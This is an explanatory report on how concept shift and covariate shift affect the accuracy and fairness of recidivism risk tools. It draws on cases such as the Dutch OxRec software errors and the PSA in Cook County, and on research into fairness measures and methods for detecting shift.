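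Without data on outcomes, we can't tell how far OxRec's scores were from the true risks. Suppose the correct formula gives someone a 39% risk but the software gives 34%. The Inspectorate counts this as an underestimate of five percentage points. If reoffending had fallen since 2012 and the person's true risk was 32%, the software's score would be closer to it than the correct formula's 39%. If reoffending had risen and the true risk was 45%, the formula would already underestimate it, and the software error would make the underestimate worse.

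The Inspectorate found that the services had not validated the tool again after introducing it. They also used it on people who weren't well represented in the original tests. The Swedish data covered only prisoners, and everyone in the Dutch non-prison group had at least one previous conviction, whereas the services also assess suspects with no convictions. The evidence for concept shift is therefore strong only for the period before the tool came into use, when the developers measured the shift and corrected the average, and its size since then is unknown.

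### Effects on advice and the suspension

It is also unknown how many decisions the errors changed. In 2023 and 2024, probation officers' final judgement agreed with OxRec's category in 78% of cases. This agreement doesn't prove that they followed the tool, since many would have reached the same view without it. But they saw its result just before giving their own, and they were told in an internal training podcast that their unaided judgement was no better than a coin toss. The Inspectorate also found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate.

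The government argues that nobody can now reconstruct what officers would have advised with the correct scores. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), another set of parliamentary answers, the state secretary said there were no known cases of people wrongly receiving heavier punishment because of an algorithm. An official, Westerik, told the news programme Nieuwsuur that wrongful early releases or longer sentences were possible but very unlikely, as DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. If the effects can't be reconstructed, the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that there were none.

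The Inspectorate informed the services of its first findings in July 2025. The services corrected the swap that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Correcting only the swap would have allowed the second software error to take effect. OxRec would have started applying the formula for non-prisoners to people who had spent less than six months in prison, and its estimates for them would have been too low. The ministry says the services will check the whole installation before they use the tool again.

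During the suspension, probation officers still assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and colleagues review their work. The services intend to bring OxRec back once they have made all the improvements, and the government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. The entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, was last changed in February 2026. It lists the tool as "in development" and states that the Dutch validation is being repeated.

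A new validation could measure the concept shift that the Inspectorate's simulation left out. If the services kept the original answers, researchers could run them through the correct formula and compare the results with what people later did. They would need to interpret the comparison with some caution, because the faulty scores may have affected who went to prison or received treatment, and so who reoffended.

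### Three borrowed tools that stayed in use

The probation services did not suspend three other borrowed tools, which they use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. All three come from a North American research group. The best known, STATIC-99R, assigns points for ten facts that mostly can't change, such as age and previous convictions. Its developers used mainly North American data from 1957 to 2007. The other two, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, cover things that can change, such as hostility and access to potential victims.

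The Inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculated these three scores, but there is less evidence that they work in the Netherlands than there is for OxRec. Researchers tested STATIC-99R on Dutch prisoners and patients from 1995 to 2002 and obtained an AUC of 0.74, higher than OxRec's. They did not check its calibration, so nobody knows whether Dutch men in the high-risk category, with a score of six or more, reoffend as often as the developers' figures suggest. The probation services had no Dutch validation of STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007.

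Local figures would be useful because the categories are hard to interpret. On STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, according to its developers, whereas on OxRec it starts at 50% for any reoffending and 30% for violence. The sexual-offence tools show officers only the category and the points, without a percentage. Officers agreed with these tools' results in 82% of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec's.

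Treating the tools differently makes sense as a response to known software errors, but it is harder to justify as a judgement about concept shift. The developers of OxRec found that a model based on Swedish records greatly overpredicted Dutch reoffending, and they adjusted for it. No Dutch study has measured whether the North American records cause the same problem.

### A tool built from many places

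The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, was built from records pooled from many US jurisdictions. Pooling makes a tool less dependent on any one place's peculiarities, but it does not remove concept shift. If the PSA's builders had combined equal numbers of records from counties A and C in the earlier example, the tool would score people without prior arrests at 15%, because they reoffend at 20% in A and 10% in C. People with priors, who reoffend at 50% in A and 30% in C, would score 40%. These scores would be right on average across the two counties, but too low for both groups in A and too high for both in C.

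The PSA's scores seem to be too high in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Of the released defendants it rated as high risk, a reported 24% were rearrested, against an expected 55%. Taken at face value, these figures give a Δ of 3.9, well above the roughly 2.5 in the Chicago study of two generations.

But the two rates are comparable only if they cover the same length of time. If defendants were rearrested at a steady pace, a group with a 55% rate over a year would reach 24% in about four months. Rearrests tend to be more frequent soon after release, so the group might reach 24% sooner. If the Cook County cases were short enough, the difference in follow-up could produce the whole gap without any concept shift.

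The 24% also covers only the people whom judges released, who may have been safer than those they detained. This could explain much of the gap if judges detained many high-risk defendants. Suppose the 55% applied to all high-risk defendants. If judges released half of them, the rearrest rate among the other half, had they been released, would have to be 86% to account for the gap. If judges released more than about 59%, their choices alone could not explain the gap, because even a 100% rearrest rate among the rest would leave the overall rate below 55%.

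In Cook County, 99% of the defendants whom the PSA flagged for a risk of new violence were not rearrested for a violent offence. This is poor evidence of concept shift, because violent rearrests before trial are so rare that most flagged defendants can avoid one even where the flag works as intended. If 0.3% of unflagged defendants were rearrested for violence, for example, the 1% rate among flagged defendants would be more than three times as high. The figure is still a serious objection to jailing people because of the flag, since it would mean detaining about 100 people to prevent one such arrest.

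Whether the link had changed depends on how often flagged people were rearrested for violence in the training data. If that rate was also 1%, there was no shift for the group as a whole. If it was 3%, Δ would be about 3, but the builders could have reported that 97% of flagged people were not rearrested for violence, which sounds almost the same as 99%. Small samples are also unreliable when the outcome is rare. Among 500 flagged people with a true risk of 1%, anything from one to ten violent rearrests would be unsurprising.

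The PSA performed better in local validations in Kentucky, in Pierce County, Washington, and in McLean County, Illinois. McLean County is in the same state as Cook County, so even a validation from elsewhere in the same state may be a poor guide to local risk. As county C showed, a good AUC wouldn't rule out a gap like Cook County's.

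## Who is treated unfairly under each kind of shift?

Concept shift gives people scores that don't match their risk, and it treats a group unfairly if its members' scores are further off than other people's. Covariate shift can leave every score right, but a group that comes to include more people with priors may still end up with a much higher false positive rate, which some researchers also consider unfair. Much of the disagreement about whether covariate shift harms fairness comes from whether researchers judge fairness by the accuracy of the scores or by false positive rates.

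### Two groups and one tool

Suppose a court uses the tool from county A, which scores people without priors at 20% and people with priors at 50%. The court flags anyone who scores above 40%. Two groups of 1,000 people each come before it, and half of each group has priors. At first the scores are right for everyone, and the false positive rate is 38% in both groups.

The next table shows two ways group 2 could change while group 1 stays the same. In the concept shift, only group 2's true rates change, to 10% and 30%. In the covariate shift, only its share of people with priors changes, to 70%.

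| | Group 1 | Group 2 after the concept shift | Group 2 after the covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with priors | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Reoffending rate without priors | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Reoffending rate with priors | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 38% | 44% | 59% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 71% | 75% | 85% |
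| AUC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

After the concept shift, the court flags half of group 2, although nobody in the group has a risk as high as 40%. After the covariate shift, everyone it flags in group 2 has a 50% risk, just like the people it flags in group 1. Yet the false positive rate makes the covariate shift look worse. In both cases the court flags 350 members of group 2 who would not have reoffended, but the rate divides this number by all the members who would not have reoffended, which is 800 after the concept shift and 590 after the covariate shift.

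An official who knew only that group 2 had the higher false positive rate could not tell which shift had occurred. In this example, checking calibration within each group would identify the shift. Among people given a 50% risk score, 50% of those in group 1 reoffend. In group 2, 30% reoffend after the concept shift and 50% after the covariate shift.

### What error rates leave out

In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova showed that a simple identity links the false positive rate to three other quantities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a recent restatement. If p is the group's overall reoffending rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR (true positive rate) is the share of reoffenders flagged, then

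FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Group 2's false positive rate after the covariate shift is 0.41 / 0.59 × 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.85, or 59%. After the concept shift, it is 0.20 / 0.80 × 0.7 / 0.3 × 0.75, or 44%. The covariate shift raised the overall rate without changing the PPV, while the concept shift lowered both. The lower overall rate reduced the false positive rate, but the lower PPV increased it. A single error rate therefore combines the effects of changes in the overall rate and the PPV.

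*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a related problem, which it calls infra-marginality. A group may have a higher false positive rate because a court applies a lower cut-off to it, which is discrimination, or because its members have a different spread of risks. Error rates depend on everyone in the group, including people far from the cut-off. Suppose that, after the covariate shift, police brought to court another 400 members of group 2 who had no priors. The group's false positive rate would fall from 59% back to 38% without helping anyone the court had already flagged.

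There is still a serious argument for caring about the 59%. Among people who would not reoffend, the court flags members of group 2 much more often than members of group 1. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats equal false positive rates as the kind of fairness that matters for due process when a court detains people, because a false positive then means jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

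*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against this standard, which conflicts with calibration whenever groups have different base rates. It notes that the base rates of men and women differ far more than those of any racial groups. A court that applied the standard consistently would therefore have to treat men and women with the same risk differently. In the example, the court could bring group 2's rate back to 38% after the covariate shift by leaving about a third of its members with priors unflagged, even though it flags people in group 1 with the same 50% risk.

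Equalising false positive rates could hide a concept shift. After group 2's true rates fell, the court could equalise the false positive rates by leaving unflagged 12% of the group's members with priors. It would still flag the other 88%, whose risk is only 30%.

A concept shift may even leave the error rates equal without any adjustment. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove that a group's true and false positive rates and its AUC stay the same under label shift, where the group's overall outcome rate changes but P(X|Y) does not.

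The risks do change, however. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome for people with predictors X are

P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0) × P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)

Only the second fraction changes, so the shift multiplies the odds of everyone in the group by the same number, the bias factor Δ. If the training data double group 2's true odds, its true risks are 11% and 33% instead of 20% and 50%. About 45% of the group has priors. Its false positive rate is 38% and its true positive rate is 71%, both the same as in group 1. The tool therefore satisfies "equalised odds", a popular fairness standard that requires both rates to be the same in every group. But everyone it flags in group 2 has a risk below the court's cut-off.

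Asiaee and Aryan present this stability as an advantage of equalised odds when overall rates are likely to change. That makes sense for an agency that mainly wants its error rates to stay equal, but it gives an auditor looking for concept shift a reason not to rely on error rates. Asiaee and Aryan also show that the share of flagged people who have the outcome does change, so the auditor could use that measure to detect the problem.

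### When everyone's risk changes

If the true rates had fallen to 10% and 30% in both groups, the court would flag half of each group, and everyone it flagged would have a true risk below the cut-off. The false positive rate would be 44% in both groups. Comparing the groups would not reveal that both had received scores that were too high, because neither group fares worse than the other.

Two standards help distinguish this equal concept shift from an unequal one. Calibration within groups requires a score of 50% to mean a 50% risk in every group. A weaker standard, sufficiency, requires only that the same score mean the same risk in every group. If a score of 50% means a 30% risk for everybody, the tool meets sufficiency but not calibration. If it means a 50% risk in group 1 and a 30% risk in group 2, the tool fails both.

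Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, draw a similar distinction for biased samples. They consider the best possible model that uses both the predictors and group membership. If a person's chance of entering the training data depends only on their outcome, the model will be miscalibrated in the target setting, but the same score will still mean the same risk in each group. If that chance also depends on the person's group, the same score may not even mean the same risk in each group.

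A concept shift that is the same for both groups can still burden one more than the other. Suppose the true rates in both groups are 10% for people without priors and 30% for people with priors, but 70% of group 2 has priors, compared with 50% of group 1. The court then wrongly flags everyone with priors, and therefore a larger share of group 2. Because the tool's error is larger for people with priors, it also overstates the average risk by 17 percentage points in group 2, compared with 15 in group 1.

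Real shifts may fall between the two cases. In Chicago, for example, the models overpredicted arrest in every racial group, but by different amounts. Using the tool can also cause an unequal shift. In the lending simulation, extra loans to the poorer group made the predictions less accurate for that group alone.

Retraining on local records may not fix an unequal shift. Pfohl and colleagues show that if people with the same predictors have different risks in different groups, a model that ignores group membership will not be calibrated within each group, however good its data. A new tool trained on equal numbers from both groups after group 2's concept shift would give scores that are too high for group 2 and too low for group 1, the same fault as in a tool built from the pooled records of counties A and C.

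*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding the people worst affected. It splits the change in a model's average error from one setting to another into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to a change in P(Y|X), then searches for subgroups in which either part is large. The average error can change little even when the error for a few people changes a lot.

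### Students at 23 colleges

Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, directly compared the effects of the two shifts. They examined how adding older and older records to the training data affects a model's accuracy and fairness. They measured accuracy by AUC and unfairness by the "AUC gap", the largest difference in AUC between any two groups.

They began with a simulation of 50 time periods, each with 5,000 people and 19 predictors. A logistic formula set each person's chance of the outcome. To create concept shift, they changed the formula's weights gradually from the first period to the last. They then trained logistic regressions on data reaching further and further back, and tested them all on the most recent period.

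With no shift, older records improved the AUC slightly at first and then made no difference. With covariate shift alone, the AUC stayed flat. With concept shift alone, it held steady for a while and then fell as older records accumulated. It fell less when both shifts occurred.

In another version, only one group's weights changed over time. As the researchers added older records, the AUC fell for that group and rose gradually for the other, because the model fit the stable group's pattern more closely. Larger differences in concept shift between groups were associated with larger AUC gaps (regression coefficient 2.51, p < 0.001). When one group had only covariate shift, the AUC gap stayed flat.

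The researchers also simulated people who belong to two groups at once, as a Black woman does. For each of two characteristics, they gave one group its own concept shift. The disparity for people in both groups could shrink if the shifts went in the same direction, while the AUC gap could grow if they went in opposite directions. Adding up the effects for each characteristic would therefore give the wrong answer for some people in both groups.

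The second part of the study used records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. The models predicted whether a first-year student would return to the same college the next autumn. For each college, the researchers trained models first on recent records and then with earlier years added, and tested them on the students who entered in 2021.

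With more historical data, the AUC barely changed at some colleges, improved modestly at others, and rose and then fell at still others.

To study fairness, Yao and colleagues divided students into four groups by gender and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented racial minority. The difference in concept shift between groups again predicted the AUC gap (coefficient 0.56, p = 0.002), but the difference in covariate shift did not (0.006, p = 0.916). No group consistently had the most shift or the worst predictions across the colleges, so a college could not assume in advance which students would get the worst predictions from its old records.

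The coefficients of 2.51 and 0.56 are not directly comparable because the researchers could measure concept shift exactly in the simulation, where they knew the true risks, but had to estimate it for the students. To do so, they averaged the outcomes of students with similar records, compared these averages between the training and test data, and removed the part of the difference that covariate shift could explain. This approach is reasonable, but the estimate may be poor where few students have similar records.

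There are other reasons to be cautious about the student results. Training periods for the same college overlap heavily, which tends to make p-values too small. Across all the colleges, neither shift had a statistically significant effect on the AUC itself. A clear effect of concept shift appeared only when the researchers divided the training sets by size, in the largest third (−0.54, p = 0.003). They also found a positive interaction between the two shifts. In their equation, this means the AUC is higher than expected from the separate effects, which suggests that the shifts reduce each other's harm, although the researchers took it as a sign that the shifts can make each other's harm worse.

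For courts, the study's main limitation is that it uses AUC, which can't show that a tool exaggerates the risk of a whole group. In the two-group example, the AUC gap is about 0.01 after the concept shift, when group 2's scores are badly wrong, and about 0.03 after the covariate shift, when they are accurate. The study is good evidence that unequal concept shift can disrupt a model's ranking more in some groups than in others, but it doesn't establish how often a group's scores are too high or too low overall.

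### Can covariate shift alone make a model unfair?

Some experiments seem to contradict Yao and colleagues. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) drew training and test data from the same datasets but selected people unevenly according to their predictors, which changed the mix of people but not the link between predictors and outcome. They measured unfairness by the difference in true positive rates between groups.

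On a German credit dataset, models that had nearly equal true positive rates in the training data became less fair as the shift grew. On the COMPAS data, one method for equalising these rates also did worse with a larger shift. But another method did almost as well as the researchers' own, even though it did not account for the shift. They concluded that this covariate shift happened to favour fairness. The German data cover only 1,000 people and each sample contained 40% of them, so the researchers averaged over ten samples because results from a single one would be unreliable.

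Much of the disagreement comes from using different fairness measures. In the two-group example, covariate shift raises group 2's true positive rate from 71% to 85%, while every score remains correct. Rezaei and colleagues would count the difference as unfair. An auditor who checked calibration would not, and Yao and colleagues would record only a small AUC gap.

Singh and colleagues also judged fairness by error rates in their simulation of flu diagnosis. As expected, a model that left out body temperature to rely on stable predictors stayed accurate as the sites became more different. But its error rates differed more between children and adults than the ordinary model's did, so it violated equalised odds more. When the researchers also required similar error rates in training, the model stayed accurate and fair by their standard.

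They tried the same approach to predict acute kidney injury from the records of about 24,000 hospital patients. They removed half of the women from the training data and deleted a kidney-related blood test from half of the test records. Leaving out the blood test and constraining the error rates reduced the fairness violation by 47% and lowered a measure of accuracy by 0.8%. The researchers created these shifts themselves, and they acknowledge that deleting test results also measures how well a model copes with missing data.

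Covariate shift can make scores miscalibrated, as well as change error rates, if the model doesn't fit every kind of person. The crude tool that ignored prior arrests was miscalibrated in county B for this reason. The court's tool could fail in the same way, because it records only whether someone has any priors. If the risk rises with the number of priors and group 2's members come to have longer records, their scores will be too low.

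This limits the earlier conclusion about calibration. Miscalibration in one group is good evidence of concept shift only if the model had learned the right rates for each kind of person. Pfohl and colleagues likewise find that under covariate shift, the best possible model stays calibrated within every group, but other models may not.

The simulation by Yao and colleagues made such errors unlikely because it generated outcomes with a logistic formula and predicted them with logistic regression, so the model could learn the right rates everywhere. Rezaei and colleagues used real data and let each predictor have only a linear effect. Where the true pattern was more complicated, the model would fit some combinations of predictor values badly, and covariate shift could make those combinations more common.

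Some supposed covariate shifts also include concept shift. The sites in the flu simulation measured temperature differently, so the change between them is a covariate shift only for a model that ignores temperature.

*Is it Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2024), a larger comparison with a similar problem, tested 26 models with ten fairness measures on five datasets, including COMPAS. None of the models designed to be fair was consistently fair after the data changed. But the researchers assumed, without testing, that P(Y|X) had stayed the same. Two of the datasets contained students' activity on a university's learning website from 2015 to 2020, and the pandemic may well have changed the link between logging in and passing a course. The COMPAS data had no dates, so the researchers altered the most important predictors artificially. If they kept each person's original outcome, as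 their description suggests, people with a given recorded value would no longer have the same risk, which would be a concept shift.

Their most useful finding, which agrees with Yao and colleagues, is that a larger difference in covariate shift between two groups did not reliably mean more unfairness. Nor was the group with more shift always the one the model treated worse. For citizens and non-citizens on one university course, the direction of the unfairness reversed. Between the early records and those from just before the pandemic, the predictors had changed more for the disadvantaged group, and the difference in error rates went against that group. By 2020, its predictors had changed even more, but the difference in error rates favoured it.

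*Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness* (Motta, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of what can happen when both shifts occur. At first, income alone decides whether a person gets a loan. Later, older people tend to have lower incomes, and each extra year of age also counts against an applicant as much as losing one unit of income. The paper describes the change mainly as a new correlation between age and income, but the new effect of age on loan decisions is a concept shift. The original model then becomes less accurate and less fair. Retraining it for accuracy gives age a large negative weight, which improves the predictions but makes approval rates for older and younger people less equal. Retraining it for equal approval rates makes the predictions less accurate.

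Research on repairs has concentrated on covariate shift. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* calls concept shift the hardest of the shifts between predictors and outcomes, but its table lists only two methods for concept shift alone, compared with 11 for covariate shift alone.

### How unfair could a tool become?

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for agencies that want to know how unfair a borrowed tool could be at worst. The agency first decides how far each group's data could plausibly differ from the training data. It can then calculate the largest unfairness that any shift within those limits could cause.

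Their simplest results concern demographic parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. For covariate shift, each group can add at most

√(f(1 − f) × V)

to the gap between the groups. Here f is the share of the group flagged in the training setting, and V measures how much the mix of people has changed. To calculate V, divide the target share of each kind of person by the training share, and take the variance of the results in the training data. In the two-group example, the ratio for people with priors is 70 / 50 = 1.4 and for people without priors it is 30 / 50 = 0.6, so V is 0.16. With f at 0.5, the limit is 0.20. The share of group 2 that the court flags did rise by 20 percentage points, so the bound is exact here. Since f(1 − f) is largest at one half, a tool that flags half of a group has the most room to become unequal.

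For label shift between two groups, the bound is

new gap ≤ old gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

where B is the largest change the agency expects in a group's overall rate. Suppose each group's reoffending rate could change by up to 15 percentage points. The true and false positive rates are 71% and 38%, a difference of 33 points, so each group could add about 5 points. The court might end up flagging one group about 10 points more often than the other. A more accurate tool has a larger difference between its true and false positive rates, so it also has a looser guarantee.

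These bounds can greatly overstate the gap when both groups' rates change in the same direction. If both rates fell by 15 points, the court would flag about 5 points fewer people in each group, and the gap would stay at zero. The bound would still allow a gap of 10 points, because it doesn't account for the direction of the change.

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million American census records from 2014 to 2018, using models that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and comparing women with men. States differed mainly in their mix of people. The main change from 2014 to 2018 was in how many people earned more than $50,000, probably in part because wages rose while the threshold stayed the same. For changes over time, the bound was higher than the real change in unfairness but of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the bound on demographic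 parity was useful only for some cut-offs.

Tools can also face concept shift when they move between places, so an agency shouldn't infer from this that the kind of shift depends on whether a tool has moved or aged. The Dutch test of OxRec, where the outcome was reoffending instead of income, found a large concept shift between two countries.

The greater limitation for risk tools is that the formulas don't cover a concept shift like the one in Chicago, where the weights of individual predictors changed. Chen and colleagues state their general principle for any shift, but they work it out only for covariate shift and label shift, and only for measures based on flagged shares or error rates. Label shift does change P(Y|X), but only by multiplying everyone's odds by the same number. An agency also can't simply add the two bounds when both shifts occur, because the second bound would depend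 on the unknown data between the two shifts.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes a broader guarantee, but for a different kind of change. It trains a model to remain stable when the demographic mix varies. The fairness guarantee then applies to every mix, and the agency doesn't need to know the mix in advance. That would help a county whose population differs from the one in the training data. It would help less where people in one group have become less likely to reoffend than their records suggest.

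Even the bounds by Chen and colleagues require a sensible limit on how much each group could change. A county with no outcome records of its own would have to guess that limit, and if it guessed too low, the guarantee would not hold.

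## How can an agency tell which kind of shift it faces?

An agency can detect covariate shift from predictors alone, but it needs local outcomes to detect concept shift. It can compare its defendants' ages and criminal records with those in the training file as soon as it adopts a tool. It has to find out whether some of its defendants reoffended before it can tell if their rate differs from that of people with the same records in the training file.

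### What predictors alone can't show

Two places can have the same mix of people but different reoffending rates, as counties A and C do. An agency that collected more files from C would only confirm that half its people have priors.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Even if an analyst knows everything about the training setting and the exact mix of people in the target setting, they can't calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy in the target setting without assuming enough about the shift to determine P(Y|X) there.

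Different assumptions about the shift can give very different estimates of reoffending. Suppose 60% of people in another county have priors, compared with 50% in A. If this is a covariate shift, A's reoffending rates for people with and without priors still apply, and 38% of people in the other county reoffend. If it is a label shift, 71% of reoffenders and 38% of everyone else have priors, as in A, so about 65% of people must reoffend for 60% to have priors overall. Both explanations fit the data on priors equally well.

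Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reached a similar result for models that return a list of plausible outcomes instead of one. A local sample with outcomes can show which link between predictors and outcome produced the target records, but even unlimited target records without outcomes can't.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for harmful shifts without using new outcomes, and tested it by swapping the outcome labels in ten datasets while leaving the predictors alone. On nine of the ten, the monitor flagged a shift no more often than when there was none, although the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. It did somewhat better on the tenth, but only because the researchers' sampling had slightly altered the predictors.

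The same monitor did detect label shift on seven datasets, because a change in the overall outcome rate usually changes the mix of predictors too. Such a monitor can therefore raise an alarm when a concept shift occurs, but the absence of an alarm is no evidence that P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

### Comparing the people, then the rates

An agency can start by comparing the two settings on one predictor at a time, such as the share of people with priors. This can miss changes in combinations, for example if young people now have longer records and older people shorter ones. To catch those, an analyst can pool the records from both settings, remove the outcomes and train a classifier to predict which setting each record came from. An AUC close to 0.5 on held-back records means the classifier found no difference in the mix of people. With prior arrests as the only predictor, the AUC would be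 0.5 for counties A and C and 0.65 for A and B.

Once outcomes are available, the agency can compare them with the scores. It should begin with the totals, then fit this line:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the score

The calibration intercept, a, should be 0, and the calibration slope, b, should be 1. (The Chicago study used a different slope, which related the probabilities themselves.) County B has these values. In county C, a is −0.85 and b is 0.97. A score of 50% has log odds of zero, so the intercept is the true log odds for people with that score. In county C, their true risk is therefore 30%. The slope is close to 1 because the tool overstates everyone's odds by nearly the same factor. A slope well below 1 would mean the scores are too spread out.

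The agency should repeat this check for each important subgroup, because scores that are too high for women and too low for men can cancel out in the overall average. If it doesn't know which groups to check, it can search for them with a method such as Bias Scan.

A tool can fit a subgroup badly even without a shift, so the agency also needs to run the same check on held-back records from the training setting.

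### Refitting the model

The agency can also fit the tool's formula to its own records and compare the new weights with the original ones. For county C, the intercept would be −2.20 instead of county A's −1.39, while the weight for priors would barely change, from 1.39 to 1.35. Priors matter about as much in C as in A, but the overall level of risk is lower. To test such differences formally, an analyst can fit one model to both sets of records, with a term for the setting and a term for its interaction with each predictor.

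Individual weights can be misleading when predictors are correlated, especially in small samples. Older people have had more time to be arrested, so refitting a model may move some weight from age to prior arrests without changing its predictions much.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) adds two checks for lenders. One measures how much better a model trained on local data would do than the borrowed one. The other introduces an artificial shift to see whether the audit responds to it. A court could do the same by doubling the odds of rearrest among women in a copy of its file. If its checks missed that change, then finding no shift of that size in the real file would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

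Sometimes the cause is clerical. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* examined a model that predicted unplanned readmissions, trained at an academic hospital and moved to one that served poorer patients. Tests linked the number of emergency visits to both covariate shift and concept shift, but the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. Once the extraction was corrected, the tests no longer showed a significant loss of accuracy from covariate shift in any subgroup. An agency should therefore check its definitions and software before it concludes that people behave differently.

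### Dividing a loss of accuracy between the two shifts

The mix of people and their risks often change together. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to estimate how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from each change.

They compare the two settings only on the kinds of people found in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of people with predictors x in the training and target settings, their shared population gives those people a weight proportional to

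p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Types of people who are common in both settings get a large weight, and types missing from either get none. With many predictors, nobody can calculate directly how common each type is, so Cai and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier that predicts which setting each record came from, giving the most weight to records it can't confidently assign to either.

Suppose a court in county F uses a tool built in county C, which gives scores of 10% and 30%. People in F reoffend at county A's rates of 20% and 50%, and 80% of them have priors. If the tool predicts reoffending only for scores of at least 50%, it predicts that nobody will reoffend, so its error rate equals the share of people who reoffend. In the shared population, 68% have priors.

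| Mix of people | Reoffending rates | Error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County C | County C | 20.0% | |
| Shared | County C | 23.7% | +3.7 (covariate shift) |
| Shared | County F | 40.5% | +16.8 (concept shift) |
| County F | County F | 44.0% | +3.5 (covariate shift) |

Concept shift accounts for 16.8 of the 24 points, or 70%. The second and third rows differ only in their reoffending rates, so the mix of people can't explain that step.

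Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted whether people had a job. They trained the model on census records from West Virginia and deliberately left out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). When they added education and trained a new model, again only on West Virginia's records, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. The method had correctly shown that people with the same recorded facts had different outcomes in the two states, but guessing why required knowledge of the states themselves.

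A risk tool can become more accurate in a new place even though its scores are wrong there, so there may be no loss of accuracy to divide. When county A's tool moves to county C, its average squared error (the squared difference between score and outcome, with reoffending counted as 1) falls from 0.205 to 0.175, because fewer people reoffend in C and outcomes are therefore easier to predict. An agency that waited for accuracy to fall would miss the problem. It can instead apply the same calculation to the unsquared difference between score and outcome, which shows that the tool overpredicts reoffending by an average of 15 percentage points, all due to concept shift.

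*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) uses a more indirect method for credit models. It tests whether changes in the mix of borrowers and covariate shift can explain a decline in performance, then attributes any remaining decline to the model itself and treats it as concept drift. That remaining decline could also come from software errors, like the swapped formulas in OxRec, or from mistakes in estimating the covariate shift.

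### Which shift is more common?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to models of income, health insurance, moving house and traffic, mostly for pairs of American states. In 169 pairs, accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Concept shift caused most of the loss in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87% according to its results. When an income model trained on data from California was tested in Puerto Rico, concept shift accounted for 89% of a ten-point loss. The researchers suspect that the main reason for concept shift is missing variables, such as local economic conditions.

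They found the opposite in their one comparison over time. A model of public health insurance lost 6.4 points of accuracy between 2010 and 2017, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of the loss. That result may not hold for other comparisons over time, since the link itself changed between generations in the Chicago study.

Later work supports the finding about places. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which used eight datasets and 172 pairs, still found that concept shift was the most common kind.

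None of these tests applied a recidivism model from one place to another, and the 169 pairs included only cases where accuracy had fallen sharply. Still, the results give a court that uses a tool from another state good reason to expect concept shift until local outcomes show otherwise.

### Waiting for outcomes

If an agency starts using a tool in January 2027 to predict two-year outcomes, it won't have complete outcomes for that year's releases until the end of 2029. *STUDD* (2021), a paper on detecting concept drift, points out that most detection methods track a model's errors as if outcomes were available right after each prediction, which is rarely true in practice.

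An agency with good archives can avoid much of the wait by scoring people it released three or more years ago, as OxRec's developers did with Dutch records. This tests the tool on the local population of that time, so the test can miss recent changes. If the training records include dates, the agency can also get an early warning by comparing rearrests within six months in both settings, though a difference may mean only that people in one place are rearrested sooner.

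Adding recent cases whose outcomes are already known can overrepresent reoffenders, because their outcomes become known first. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, using reoffending within five years as the outcome. The researchers had to wait until follow-up ended in 2024 to test their models on people released in 2019. For training, they used everyone released from 2010 to 2014 but only known reoffenders from 2015 to 2018, because nobody could yet confirm who would not reoffend.

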